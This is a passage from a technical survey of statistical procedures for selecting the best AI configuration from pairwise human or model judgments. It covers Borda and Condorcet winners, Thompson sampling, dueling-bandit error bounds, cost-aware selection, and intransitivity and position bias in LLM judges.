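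Because of such interactions, OCBA has no simple equivalent here. The chance that a rival overtakes the best candidate depends on two sample sizes when candidates are scored separately, but on 2k − 3 when they are compared in pairs, and each pair affects the chances of several rivals at once. Li and colleagues know of no exact version of the OCBA ratios for this problem, even with normally distributed outcomes. In *Ranking and selection for pairwise comparison*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) derive approximate conditions and adjust the sampling to balance them, but the result falls short of the true optimum.

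Bayesian procedures have a different difficulty, because posterior PCS is hard to compute. If the developer starts with a uniform prior, treating every win probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the posterior for each pair is a beta distribution. A Borda score is the average of k − 1 win probabilities, and the posterior distribution of that average has no convenient formula. The scores of different candidates are also dependent, because p(i,j) and p(j,i) come from the same results. Posterior PCS for ten candidates is therefore an integral over 45 unknown probabilities.

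The developer can estimate that integral by drawing many random matrices from the posterior and counting how often the current leader is best. This works well as a single check at the end. A procedure that looks one step ahead would have to repeat the estimate for both possible results of every pair before each comparison, which means 90 estimates with ten candidates and 9,900 with a hundred. A single result also often changes posterior PCS so little that simulation error would hide the difference.

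Groves and Branke (2019), in *Top-κ selection with pairwise comparisons*, made the calculation manageable by treating the posteriors as normal. They adapted both OCBA and a look-ahead rule called the knowledge gradient to choosing the best few candidates. In their tests, the adapted methods matched or beat the leading racing algorithms, which drop candidates as evidence accumulates. According to Li and colleagues, this work assumes that each comparison produces a score with normal noise, such as the margin of a win. Binary outcomes fit that assumption poorly. If a candidate wins all ten of its comparisons with another, the posterior mean of its win probability is 0.917 and the standard deviation is 0.077. A normal distribution with those values puts about 14 percent of its probability above 1, which is impossible. Such unanimous results aren't rare, since they occur in about 18 percent of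 pairs after ten comparisons when win probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

### Why the knowledge gradient gets stuck

The knowledge gradient chooses the sample that would be most valuable if it were the last one before the decision. Priekule and Meisel (2017), in *A Bayesian Ranking and Selection Problem with Pairwise Comparisons*, applied it to Borda scores and compared two versions with pure exploration. The value of comparing i and j is

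E[highest Borda estimate after the comparison] − highest Borda estimate now.

With binary results, this value is often exactly zero for every pair. Suppose there are ten candidates, each pair has had ten comparisons, and the priors are uniform. The estimate of p(i,j) after W wins is (W + 1)/12. One more win raises it to (W + 2)/13, an increase of at most 11/156 (about 0.07), which occurs when W is 0. A Borda score averages nine such estimates, so one result moves it by at most 0.0078. A comparison between the leader and the runner-up moves their scores in opposite directions, so it can narrow the gap between them by at most 0.016. If the leader is further ahead than that, no single result can change the choice.

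The expected improvement is then zero because the gains and losses cancel. Suppose the leader has won seven of ten comparisons with some opponent, so its estimated chance of winning the next is two thirds. A win would raise its Borda estimate by 0.0028 and a loss would lower it by 0.0057. Since a win is twice as likely as a loss, the average change is zero. The leader stays in front either way, so the highest estimate has the same expected value as before. The same is true for every other pair, so the rule has no basis for choosing among them.

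A lead of 0.02 is enough to cause this. The posterior standard deviation of the difference between two Borda scores is typically about 0.06 at this stage, so a candidate with that lead has only about a 63 percent chance of truly being better than the runner-up. In problems with randomly generated win probabilities, the average lead after these initial comparisons is about 0.05, three times the limit. The problem gets worse with more candidates, because with 100 candidates the limit falls to about 0.0014 while the average lead falls only to about 0.01.

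Looking several steps ahead would help, since several results together can change the leader even when no single result can, but Li and colleagues found it difficult to determine how many steps to use. Their tests used a version of the knowledge gradient that samples a random pair whenever every value is zero. The values are never all zero when outcomes are normally distributed, because a single result always has some chance of being extreme enough to change the leader. *Knowledge Gradient Procedure to Select the Best System Under Pairwise Comparisons* extends the method to pairs, assuming normally distributed outcomes.

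### Top-two Thompson sampling

Li and colleagues instead adapt Thompson sampling, which draws a set of possible true values from the posterior and acts as if they were correct. The original version tests each candidate with probability equal to its posterior probability of being the best. A candidate with a 95 percent posterior probability of being best would therefore get about 95 percent of the samples, leaving few to check its rivals. Daniel Russo's top-two version gives that candidate only about half of the samples.

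For preferences, each step goes as follows:

1. Draw a win probability for every pair from its posterior, and calculate all the Borda scores in the resulting matrix. Call the candidate with the highest score the leader.
2. With probability one half, choose the leader. Otherwise, draw new matrices until a different candidate has the highest score, and choose that one. (Li and colleagues stop after 100 attempts, because a different winner may almost never appear once the posterior is concentrated.)
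3. Choose an opponent. The first rule, TTTS+Random, picks any other candidate at random. The second, TTTS+MaxVar, picks the one whose win probability against the chosen candidate has the largest posterior variance.
4. Ask the judge to compare the two, and update the posterior for that pair.

When the budget runs out, the procedure selects the candidate with the highest average observed win rate over its opponents. It requires only random draws from beta distributions, not posterior PCS or a formula for the best shares.

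The "top-two" method tests each of the two strongest candidates against the whole field, which suits a Borda score, but doesn't necessarily compare them with each other. TTTS+MaxVar favors close contests because they leave the most uncertainty about the win probability. If a candidate is 5–5 against one opponent and 10–0 against another, the rule gives the first pair about 30 more comparisons before it returns to the second.

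TTTS+MaxVar favors the opponent with the largest variance too strongly. Suppose a candidate has only two opponents, which it beats with probability 0.5 and 0.9, and gets 100 comparisons. TTTS+Random splits them about 50–50 and TTTS+MaxVar about 74–26. The two variances, p(1 − p)/n, add up to 0.0068 under both rules, while the best split, about 62–38, gives 0.0064. In general, a candidate's Borda estimate is equally precise under both rules, ignoring the comparisons in which it serves as someone else's opponent. TTTS+MaxVar would reach the better split if it instead chose the opponent for which one more comparison would reduce the variance most.

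### How the rules performed

Li and colleagues tested both rules on randomly generated problems with 10 to 100 candidates. They drew every win probability independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, compared every pair ten times at the start, and set the total budget at 1,000 comparisons per candidate. They repeated each case 10,000 times, drawing new win probabilities each time.

| Candidates | Pairs | Budget | Used by initial comparisons | Average per pair |
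|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 10,000 | 4.5% | 222 |
| 20 | 190 | 20,000 | 9.5% | 105 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 50,000 | 24.5% | 41 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 100,000 | 49.5% | 20 |

The two Thompson rules performed about equally well and beat the other methods in all four cases, by a larger margin when there were more candidates. The knowledge gradient with random sampling as a fallback was only slightly better than choosing every pair at random. Groves and Branke's method with the normal approximation did poorly, especially with 10 and 20 candidates. It may have done less badly with more candidates because an average over more opponents is closer to a normal distribution.

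In the largest case, even the best rules had a PCS not much above 0.85. But the expected loss in average win probability was small, below about 0.7 percentage points for every method, because 100 random Borda scores lie close together.

These results may not hold elsewhere, partly because the candidates are so close. About 95 percent of the 100 true Borda scores in these matrices fall between 0.44 and 0.56, and a candidate's results against one opponent don't help predict its results against another. Results among real configurations are usually more consistent, and a method that used this consistency could need far fewer comparisons. The tests also suit the Thompson rules unusually well if Li and colleagues used the uniform prior they describe as natural, because that prior is exactly the distribution that generated the win probabilities. The tests didn't include an elimination method such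 as Sequential Halving.

The initial comparisons would also be a problem with a smaller budget. A developer with 20 configurations needs 1,900 judgments just to compare every pair ten times. In *Exploiting Transitivity for Top-k Selection with Score-Based Dueling Bandits*, Groves and Branke (2020) try to reduce this number by assuming that candidates follow a consistent order. Their method uses scores instead of the win-or-lose results used by earlier methods of this kind.

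Li and colleagues describe their rules as heuristics and have not proved a bound on the error probability at any finite budget. It is also unclear how fast the error falls as the budget grows, because Li and Wan's result on zero error exponents for binary scores assumes independent candidates and hasn't been proved for pairs.

### A guarantee from random opponents

A simple reduction, described in *Sparse Dueling Bandits* (Jamieson, Katariya and colleagues, 2015), gives a finite-budget bound for the Borda winner. Each test of candidate i compares it with an opponent drawn at random from all the others. The probability that i wins is exactly its Borda score. The result is therefore an ordinary binary score, and the developer can use any fixed-budget procedure for scores, along with its published bound.

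In the three-candidate example with 500 comparisons, Audibert and colleagues' bound for Successive Rejects limits the error probability to about 0.5 percent. The bound is much weaker for harder problems. With ten candidates, 10,000 comparisons and a lead of 0.055, about the average for Li and colleagues' random matrices, the bound is 9 percent at best.

The reduction wastes information because it records each result for only one of the two candidates. The developer also has to keep drawing opponents from the original set, even after eliminating some candidates, so that the target stays the same. But the method doesn't require comparing every pair first.

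### Bounds for the Condorcet winner

Saad and colleagues provide a fixed-budget algorithm and error bounds for finding a different target, the Condorcet winner. They assume that one exists, but random matrices like those in Li and colleagues' tests seldom have one.

Their algorithm works in rounds and drops the lowest-scoring eighth of the remaining candidates in each. It uses margins, meaning p(i,j) − 1/2, so a negative margin is a loss on average. Within a round, every survivor gets the same number of comparisons. A quarter of these go to searching for the opponent that beats it most heavily, and another quarter to measuring the margin against that opponent. The search covers all the original candidates, because one that has already been eliminated may still provide the clearest evidence against a survivor. The other half estimates a low point in the candidate's range of margins against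 the other survivors, between the lowest eighth and the lowest quarter. The candidate's score is

min(margin against its strongest opponent, 0) + low point of its margins.

A Condorcet winner beats every other candidate, so its first term is close to zero and its second is positive. At least a quarter of the survivors must lose to or tie with about a quarter of the others, so their second term is zero or negative. The first term further lowers the score of any candidate with one heavy defeat. This penalty helps when the winner beats everyone narrowly but the others beat one another decisively.

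Saad and colleagues prove two bounds on the error probability. The first depends on H, now the sum of 1/Δ² over the Condorcet winner's opponents, where Δ is its margin against each:

e(T) ≤ 27 k ln(k) ln(T) × exp(−cT / (ln(T) ln(k) H)).

The paper doesn't calculate the constant c in its bound. Suppose there are ten candidates and the winner beats each of the others 60 percent of the time, so H is 900. Even if c were 1, the bound would require about 310,000 comparisons for an error level of 5 percent. A developer who compared every pair 155 times, about 7,000 comparisons in total, would find the winner with about 95 percent probability.

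The second bound can be much better in principle. Suppose the winner beats nine other candidates only 51 percent of the time, while those nine form a cycle in which each beats the next 90 percent of the time. H is then 90,000, but finding and confirming a heavy defeat for each of the nine takes only a few hundred comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithms. However, the theorem multiplies the number of comparisons needed for the search by the sixth power of that number's logarithm, a factor of about 64,000 here. The theorem therefore helps identify which features of a matrix can make selection easier, but it gives no usable budget for ten candidates. The algorithm also returns an arbitrary candidate, without comparing any, if its budget is below about 1,400 comparisons for ten candidates or 27,600 for a hundred.

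In the other direction, Saad and colleagues prove minimax lower bounds, which limit what any procedure can achieve on the hardest matrix of a given kind. For any list of winning margins below 0.25, there is a matrix with those margins on which the error probability is at least

(1/4) × exp(−22T/H).

Together with the first upper bound, this lower bound shows that H gives the right rate for that class of matrices, up to constants and logarithmic factors. It is of little help in assessing a particular budget. In the example with 60 percent win rates, it only rules out reaching 5 percent error with fewer than about 66 comparisons. Another of their lower bounds covers matrices in which many candidates have only a few clear defeats hidden among near-ties. The number of comparisons needed for even a moderate chance of success then grows with the square of the number of candidates, because the procedure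 has to search a long list of opponents for each one.

These results describe the worst matrix in a class, but a developer would rather have a lower bound for one particular matrix. Saad and colleagues prove results closer to that for fixed confidence, but they conjecture that getting them for a fixed budget is considerably harder and may be impossible. A fixed-confidence procedure must confirm its winner before stopping. If two unbeaten candidates are exactly tied, it can't do so and may run forever. This need for confirmation gives a lower bound on its sample size for nearby matrices without a tie. The argument fails for a fixed-budget procedure, which always stops and names a winner. The available proofs instead use symmetric matrices, in which several candidates look so alike that a procedure can do little better than guess among them, but most matrices lack this symmetry.

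### Mixing ratings with comparisons

A developer may be able to ask judges to rate individual candidates thumbs-up or thumbs-down, as well as to compare pairs. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, study how to divide a small budget between ratings and comparisons. They expect ratings to be most useful early, when a few can separate the promising candidates from the poor ones. Comparisons are better at ordering candidates of similar quality, but at the start many would be wasted on pairs of poor candidates.

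To combine the two kinds of evidence, they assume that each candidate has a single hidden utility θ. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then

P(i is preferred to j) = Φ(β₁(θᵢ − θⱼ)) and P(i gets a thumbs-up) = Φ(β₀(θᵢ − θ₀)).

Here θ₀ is the quality a candidate needs for an even chance of approval, and β₁ and β₀ measure how accurate comparisons and ratings are. Like the Bradley–Terry model, this one rules out cycles and leaves far fewer quantities to estimate. It also lets one result inform the estimates of candidates that weren't involved in it. If A has beaten B and C has beaten D, a win for B over C is also evidence that A is better than D.

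Goldberger and Rudi encounter the same zero values with the knowledge gradient. They therefore value an evaluation by how much it should reduce the expected size of selection errors, even if its result can't change the current selection. They set a threshold so that the expected number of candidates above it equals the number to be selected. They then add up how far each selected candidate is expected to fall below the threshold and how far each rejected candidate is expected to exceed it, counting zero when a candidate is on the correct side. The procedure picks the rating or comparison expected to reduce this total the most per unit of budget. Near the end of the budget, when there is little time left to use new information, it switches to the knowledge gradient.

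One of their early versions overvalued ratings. A rating helps show whether the candidates are good overall, which reduces uncertainty about every candidate's utility but doesn't help to choose among the candidates. They corrected this by letting the threshold rise and fall with the candidates' utilities.

The simulations had 10 to 160 candidates and a budget of four units per candidate. A rating used one unit and a comparison used two or three. Ratings were correct 75 percent of the time and comparisons 85 percent. With 40 candidates, the budget would cover 160 ratings or, at three units each, 53 comparisons, far fewer than the 780 possible pairs.

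Ratings alone did poorly, with an expected opportunity cost 1.34 to 15.9 times that of the mixed method. Comparisons alone did about as well as the mixed method when each comparison used two units of the budget. When each used three, the expected opportunity cost rose by 57 to 167 percent for comparisons alone, but by only 43 to 88 percent for the mixed method, which could collect more ratings instead. A simple schedule that used half the budget on ratings and the rest on comparisons did worse than the mixed method in 22 of 24 cases, by up to 29 percent. In the other two it did slightly better, though within the margin of error.

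The full method also beat the knowledge gradient in 23 of the 24 cases, even when the knowledge gradient used Goldberger and Rudi's rule as its fallback instead of random sampling. Getting stuck therefore doesn't fully explain the knowledge gradient's losses. Choosing every evaluation for its immediate effect also leaves it with less useful information later.

Collecting evaluations in batches reduced these advantages. Compared with choosing one evaluation at a time, dividing the budget into 32 rounds raised the expected loss by 5 to 8 percent, and using four rounds raised it by 31 to 145 percent.

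Goldberger and Rudi prove that the expected loss approaches zero as the budget grows if the procedure uses their threshold rule throughout, but they don't give an error bound for a particular budget. Their simulated judges followed the hidden-utility model. When they gave the method incorrect accuracies or made the judges differ from one another, the expected loss usually changed by less than 30 percent, though it rose by 74 percent in one case where judges were much more accurate than assumed. They didn't test judges who use different standards for the two tasks. If people approve answers for being correct but prefer the more fluent of two answers, ratings and comparisons measure different qualities, and combining them could select a candidate that isn't the best by either standard.

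## Fixed-confidence selection from preferences

A developer who wants to limit the chance of error to a set level needs a procedure that stops only when the comparisons justify its choice. To find the Borda winner, the developer can compare each candidate with random opponents and use any existing fixed-confidence procedure for scores. Most other work on preferences aims to find the Condorcet winner and assumes that one exists.

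### Two ways to prove a winner

Suppose that A is the Condorcet winner. A direct proof shows that A beats every other candidate. If Δ(A,i) is A's margin over candidate i, meaning p(A,i) − 1/2, the direct proof takes on the order of

ln(1/delta) × Σ 1/Δ(A,i)² comparisons, summed over A's opponents.

A proof by defeats shows instead that every other candidate loses to someone more than half the time. If a Condorcet winner exists, it is the only candidate with no such defeat, so it must be A. One defeat per candidate is enough, and the heaviest is the quickest to confirm. If L(i) is the margin of candidate i's heaviest defeat, the cost is on the order of

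ln(1/delta) × Σ 1/L(i)², summed over the same candidates.

In the earlier example, A beats nine others only 51 percent of the time, and those nine form a cycle in which each beats the next 90 percent of the time. The first sum is 90,000 and the second is 56. With a delta of 0.05, and ignoring constants, the direct proof needs roughly 270,000 comparisons and the proof by defeats roughly 170. The saving can be much smaller. If A beats B and C 51 percent of the time and B beats C 90 percent of the time, the sum falls only from 20,000 to about 10,000, because B loses only to A.

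Haddenhorst, Bengs and Hüllermeier (2021) proved in *Identification of the Generalized Condorcet Winner in Multi-dueling Bandits* that no procedure can use fewer comparisons than a proof by defeats, apart from constants. To rule out candidate i, a procedure has to distinguish the real matrix from a hypothetical one in which i wins the comparisons it actually loses. Only comparisons between i and the candidates that beat it help. Each pair has just one loser, so no comparison helps to rule out two candidates, and the numbers of comparisons needed to rule out each candidate add up. In the example with ten candidates, the bound is only about 11 comparisons, which covers confirming the defeats but not finding out which opponents to use.

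### Explore, then verify

*Verification Based Solution for Structured MAB Problems* (Karnin, 2016) separates finding the defeats from confirming them. An exploration phase, which may fail with some fixed probability such as 10 percent, identifies a likely winner and, for each other candidate, the opponent that beats it by the largest margin. A verification phase then tests those k − 1 defeats with fresh comparisons at the strict error level delta. If it can't confirm them, the procedure starts again. Only the verification phase depends on delta, so when delta is tiny, the whole procedure takes about as many comparisons as verification alone.

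At ordinary values of delta, exploration can require far more comparisons than verification. According to Saad and colleagues, the bound for exploration includes the sum of 1/Δ(A,i)² over A's opponents, which is 90,000 in the ten-candidate example, and a sum over all pairs. With 100 candidates and no win probability above 90 percent, the sum over all pairs is at least about 100²/0.4², or 62,500, before constants and logarithms.

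A simple tournament can need fewer comparisons than explore-then-verify. Haddenhorst and colleagues compare two candidates until one is clearly better, then match the winner with the next candidate. They tested this on random problems with ten candidates in which the stronger member of every pair won at least 60 percent of the time. The tournament needed about 14,300 comparisons on average, while explore-then-verify needed about 26,100. But a tournament may waste many comparisons on two nearly equal candidates that would both lose to A.

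### How hard to look for a strong opponent

Saad and colleagues reduce the number of comparisons spent on exploration by not always looking for the opponent that beats a candidate by the largest margin. If s opponents beat a candidate by at least Δ, finding one of them takes on the order of k/(sΔ²) comparisons, and confirming the defeat takes ln(1/delta)/Δ². Suppose there are 100 candidates, and one candidate loses to a single opponent 90 percent of the time and to 49 others 65 percent of the time.

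| Defeat used | To find it | To confirm, delta = 0.05 | To confirm, delta = 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 90 percent loss | 625 | 19 | 144 |
| Any loss of at least 65 percent | 89 | 133 | 1,023 |

A stricter delta justifies a longer search. At a delta of 0.05, settling for a 65 percent loss takes 222 comparisons, while finding the 90 percent loss takes 644. At a delta of 10⁻¹⁰, finding the 90 percent loss takes 769 comparisons, fewer than the 1,112 needed when settling for the 65 percent loss.

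Their fixed-confidence algorithm finds this balance without knowing the margins. It repeatedly runs their fixed-budget elimination algorithm, doubling the budget until it can certify a winner. Each round scores candidates by combining their heaviest known defeat with a low point in their margins against the survivors, then drops the lowest-scoring eighth. The algorithm can certify the last survivor directly, by testing it against every other candidate, or indirectly, by checking that every dropped candidate had a score clearly below zero when it was dropped. A Condorcet winner has no true defeats, so it is unlikely to have had such a score.

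Up to logarithmic factors, the algorithm needs no more comparisons than whichever of these two proofs requires fewer. However, the meaning of "clearly below zero" depends on a constant that Saad and colleagues don't calculate. For their simulations, they chose a numerical factor for each method to offset conservative constants, so the results show typical speed, not the number of comparisons needed for the proven guarantee.

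They also prove that the search is unavoidable in general. For any matrix with a Condorcet winner, no ties and no margin above 0.25, and for any procedure with the guarantee, every losing candidate's margins can be shuffled among the opponents that beat it so that the procedure must sometimes search for the heavy defeats. The shuffle doesn't change who beats whom, so the search can be necessary even when the candidates have a consistent ranking. But the shuffle depends on the procedure, so the developer's own matrix may be easier. A developer who already knows of one strong configuration that beats most of the others can skip much of the search.

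One set of simulations had 64 candidates and a delta of 0.1. About 30 percent of the pairs of losing candidates had a clear favorite, and the rest were exactly tied. Saad and colleagues varied the favorite's win rate from 70 to 95 percent. Their algorithm needed fewer comparisons than MidSearch, a 2024 method that relies on the winner's own margins. Explore-then-verify improved as the favorite's win rate rose and was sometimes competitive. In simulations with 100 to 900 candidates, the number of comparisons it needed rose much faster than the new algorithm's, which grew the slowest of the three. The winner in these larger problems beat every other candidate at least 80 percent of the time, so they test how the methods scale, but not how they perform when the winner is nearly tied with its rivals.

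### Average runs and unlucky runs

Karnin's bound is on the average number of comparisons, while the new bounds are on a high quantile, the number of comparisons that a run exceeds with probability at most delta. The average and the quantile can differ by a factor as large as k.

Suppose there are 100 candidates and only one opponent clearly beats candidate X, winning 55 percent of their comparisons. The Condorcet winner also beats X, but by a far smaller margin. Confirming the 55 percent defeat takes about 400 × ln(1/delta) comparisons, while searching all the opponents for the one responsible takes about 40,000. Suppose also that each search succeeds 90 percent of the time and is repeated if it fails.

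With a delta of one in a million, confirming the defeat takes about 5,500 comparisons. The average run needs 1.1 searches and about 50,000 comparisons in total. But to keep the chance of a longer run to one in a million, the developer has to allow for six searches, or about 245,000 comparisons. As delta shrinks further, the average grows only because confirmation takes more comparisons, while the quantile also grows because the developer has to allow for more searches. The ratio of the quantile to the average is about five at this delta and eventually approaches 44.

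Saad and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this difference. The difference matters to a developer who has to cap the run. The earlier method for converting a fixed-confidence procedure to a fixed budget also requires a limit on the quantile.

### Expensive and cheap opponents

Comparing two models means paying for an output from each, so a strong opponent may not be the best one to use. Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026), in *Cost-Aware Best Arm Identification via Dueling Feedback*, prove that if an output from candidate i costs c(i), the expected total cost is at least

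ln(1/(4 delta)) × Σ min over j of (c(i) + c(j)) / kl(p(i,j), 1/2).

The sum covers every candidate except the Condorcet winner, and the minimum covers the opponents that beat candidate i. The corresponding bound for scores requires solving an optimization problem, because each test of the leader helps to rule out all its rivals. Here each comparison helps to rule out only its loser, so the smallest number of comparisons needed to rule out each candidate has a simple formula.

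Suppose an output from A costs 30 cents and outputs from B and C cost 1 cent each. A beats B 60 percent of the time and C 70 percent, and B beats C 65 percent. With a delta of 0.05, ruling out C costs at least 70 cents using B and about $6 using A, so B is the better opponent for C even though A beats C more often. Ruling out B requires at least 80 comparisons with A, which cost nearly $25. The lower bound on the total cost is therefore about $25.50.

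Their algorithm is a version of Track-and-Stop that uses this formula to calculate the best share for each pair. To decide when to stop, it measures the evidence against each candidate as

E(i) = Σ n(i,j) kl(p̂(i,j), 1/2), summed over the opponents that have beaten i more often than not,

where n(i,j) is the number of comparisons and p̂ the observed win rate. It stops when the evidence against every other candidate exceeds the evidence against the leader by a threshold. As delta approaches zero, its cost approaches the lower bound.

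Gharat and colleagues tested the algorithm on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. The data covered text, image generation, vision and search, and included the cost of each model's answers. The algorithm cost less than both a version that ignored prices and a cost-aware form of explore-then-verify. A variant with the same sampling rule, but a stopping rule based on confidence intervals, cost even less. These tests used a delta of 10⁻¹⁰, which favors methods that are optimal for tiny deltas. At a delta of 0.05, the logarithm in the bound is about 13 times smaller, so the cost of learning which pairs to compare matters more.

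### Ranking every model

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues aim instead to rank all the models. For each pair, their procedure places two bets of the kind described earlier. One gains when people prefer the first model, and the other when they prefer the second. The procedure stops when either bet reaches 1/alpha dollars. Unless the models are exactly tied, only one of the bets can lead to a wrong answer, so the chance of naming the worse model is at most alpha.

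The procedure also chooses which prompts to use, favoring those on which people are likely to prefer the model that is ahead. Uncorrected, this would bias the result. Suppose there are two equally important prompts, and people prefer the first model 90 percent of the time on prompt A and 60 percent on prompt B. The model's true win rate is 75 percent, but if the procedure picked prompt A 80 percent of the time, the observed rate would be 84 percent. To correct for this, the procedure multiplies the money in both bets by an importance weight, which is the prompt's intended share divided by the probability of picking it. The weight is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for prompt A and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for prompt B. Poor predictions of people's preferences can slow the procedure down, but they don't raise the error probability above alpha.

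The benefit from choosing prompts is modest. In this example, even perfect knowledge of both probabilities would reduce the number of comparisons by about 9 percent. In the experiments, a language model predicted people's preferences from the prompts and earlier results. With these predictions, the procedure needed fewer judgments than choosing prompts at random in 57 to 59 percent of trials.

Sorting saves much more, because merge sort and quicksort don't compare every pair. The procedure also gives a larger error allowance to comparisons that would need many judgments to settle, and to near-ties, where a mistake does little harm to the ranking. The table shows the results with quicksort on three collections of preference data. Agreement is the average probability that a person's preference between two models matches their order in the ranking.

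| Data | Models | Judgments used | Agreement | Agreement of a Bradley–Terry fit to all judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 46 | 9.7% | 61.0% | 62.6% |
| PPE | 19 | 21.8% | 59.3% | 59.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 17 | 6.8% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

On LMArena, quicksort with equal error allowances used 15.0 percent of the judgments, so adapting the allowances saved about a third of them.

These percentages don't measure how much data it takes to select one model, and agreement barely depends on which model comes first. If people prefer the best of 46 models to the runner-up 52 percent of the time, swapping those two lowers agreement by about 0.004 percentage points. The procedure guarantees that its ranking will probably match the one the same sorting method would produce if it knew the true winner of every pair. If there is a Condorcet winner, that ranking puts it first, because it never loses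 a comparison. But a developer who needs only the winner would be collecting extra data to sort the rest. Merge sort may compare as many as 213 pairs of 46 models, while a knockout tournament compares 45. The Condorcet winner is in at most six of those 45 pairs, and only a mistake in one of its own pairs can eliminate it, so the developer can divide delta by six instead of 45.

### When there is no winner to find

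Most of these guarantees for selecting a winner do not cover the case where no Condorcet winner exists. In the earlier cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60 percent of the time. A procedure that requires a direct proof will probably never stop on this cycle. *Copeland Dueling Bandits* (2015) considers this risk unacceptable in industry, where each comparison may be a costly live experiment. A procedure that uses a proof by defeats instead stops once it has shown that two of the three candidates each lose to another candidate. It then names the third as the winner, although the third loses too, so its choice depends on which defeats it confirms first.

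*Testification of Condorcet Winners in Dueling Bandits* (Haddenhorst, Bengs and colleagues, 2021) combines testing with identification, so that a procedure can either name the Condorcet winner or answer that there is none. The developer sets separate limits on the error probability when there is a winner and when there isn't. The algorithm compares a pair of candidates until it is confident which is better, then moves on to another pair. It stops when it has found one candidate better than each of the others, which it names as the winner, or when it has found every candidate worse than some other, in which case it answers that there is no winner.

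With a good order of comparisons, the algorithm needs to determine which candidate is preferred in at most 2k − ⌊log₂k⌋ − 2 of the pairs among k candidates. That is 15 of the 45 pairs for ten candidates and 34 of the 190 for twenty.

The developer must also specify a margin, h, by which the better candidate's win rate exceeds 50 percent in every pair. With ten candidates, an h of 0.1 and both error limits at 5 percent, the algorithm draws an arrow once one candidate has won at least 15 more comparisons than the other. If the better one wins 60 percent of the time, this takes about 75 comparisons on average, so 15 such pairs take about 1,100. If the better one wins only 51 percent of the time, the arrow points the wrong way about 35 percent of the time. The guarantee no longer requires a winner to exist, but it still requires every pair to meet the margin.

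Dropping the assumption that a winner exists can greatly increase the number of comparisons needed. Haddenhorst and colleagues prove that any procedure able both to identify a winner and to report that none exists needs at least a constant times ln(1/delta) × Σ 1/Δ(A,i)² comparisons when A is the winner. This is what it takes to show directly that A beats every other candidate. Showing that every other candidate loses to someone isn't enough, because A might lose as well. In the ten-candidate example, the sum is again 90,000 rather than 56.

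A developer could instead look for a Copeland winner, which always exists. Saad and colleagues note that when there is a Condorcet winner, the known fixed-confidence bound for finding a Copeland winner is weaker than their own bound. Apart from constants, the Copeland bound is the largest value, over all candidates i, of ln(1/delta) × Σ 1/Δ(i,j)², so a near-tie between two losing candidates can make it very large.

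### When the estimates have no winner

Even when a Condorcet winner exists, the observed win rates may not show one. Suppose again that A beats B and C 51 percent of the time and B beats C 90 percent of the time, and that each pair has had 100 comparisons. In about a third of such experiments, no candidate leads both of the others. About a fifth of all experiments produce a cycle, and the rest of that third have a tie. In these cases, a procedure that bases its next comparison on the apparent winner has no apparent winner to use.

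Wang and You (2026), in *Ranking-and-Selection with Multiple Correct Answers and Non-Answerable Estimates*, solve this by nominating the candidate with the least evidence against it. Like Gharat and colleagues, they measure the evidence against candidate i as E(i) and compare candidates by the difference in E(i). If A leads B by 52 to 48, B leads C by 90 to 10 and C leads A by 51 to 49, the evidence is about 0.02 against A, 0.08 against B and 37 against C. The procedure nominates A, but the difference between A and B is 0.06, far below the stopping threshold of about 4.9 at a delta of 0.05.

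The ENDS algorithm also chooses the next comparison. It draws a possible preference matrix from the posterior, picks a candidate, and finds the rival with the least evidence against it. It then compares that rival with an opponent that beats that rival in the drawn matrix, favoring pairs that already contribute much of the evidence. The random draws keep a few unlucky early results from determining the choice.

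Wang and You tested ENDS on 1,000 random problems of the kind described earlier, with ten candidates and a win rate of at least 60 percent for the stronger one in each pair. Each problem had a Condorcet winner, and every method found it.

| Method | Average comparisons |
|---|---|
| ENDS | 295 |
| Equal sampling with the same stopping rule | 809 |
| Tournament | 14,509 |
| Explore-then-verify | 26,281 |

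Most of the improvement comes from the stopping rule. Even with equal sampling, it needs only about a thirtieth as many comparisons as explore-then-verify, and choosing pairs better reduces the number by a further factor of less than three. Wang and You acknowledge this, and also that their threshold is heuristic. They haven't proved that it keeps the error probability below delta, whereas the slower methods have such proofs.

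The stopping rule also doesn't protect against a true cycle. In the three-way cycle with 60 percent win rates, the evidence against each candidate grows at the same average rate, but so do the chance differences between them. After 1,000 comparisons of each pair, the candidate with the least evidence against it leads the next by about 5.3 on average, just above the threshold of about 5.2. The rule is therefore likely to stop after a few thousand comparisons and select whichever candidate has been luckiest. Wang and You suggest allowing "no winner" as an answer, but didn't test it.

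## Choosing an AI configuration from human or model judgments

Procedures that look for a Condorcet winner can fail if the judge's preferences form a cycle. Many developers now use a language model as the judge because it costs less than paying people, so it matters how consistent such judges are.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They used AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions with stored answers from many models. For each pair of answers, the judge gave a probability of preferring the first. The researchers ran every comparison twice in each order, averaged the results, and counted an average between 47.5 and 52.5 percent as a tie.

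They then counted the instructions on which a judge's preferences among three models were inconsistent, including cycles and milder contradictions, such as A beating B when both tie with C.

| Models compared | GPT-4-Turbo | Without the tie range | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Without the tie range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both gaps large | 4.0% | 0.2% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| Second gap small | 6.0% | 1.2% | 22.5% | 0.2% |
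| First gap small | 4.0% | 1.0% | 22.9% | 1.9% |
| Both gaps small | 8.5% | 2.9% | 20.9% | 2.0% |

A judge that tossed a coin for each pair would produce a cycle 25 percent of the time, so GPT-4-Turbo was far from random even on closely matched models. GPT-3.5-Turbo's low figures without the tie range aren't evidence that it judges well, because the order of the answers changed at least one of its three preferences on over 96 percent of instructions. After averaging, most of its preferences were close to one half, and Xu and colleagues suspect that other fixed biases, such as favoring longer answers, then decided them consistently.

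Order also affected GPT-4-Turbo. When all three models were closely matched, swapping the two answers changed its preference in about 40 percent of comparisons. Its three preferences were inconsistent on only one of the 217 instructions where swapping changed none of them, but on 67 of the other 588. Xu and colleagues conclude that position bias is a major cause of the inconsistency but not the only one. Its exact share is hard to determine, because order matters most when the answers are about equally good, and a judge might contradict itself on those anyway.

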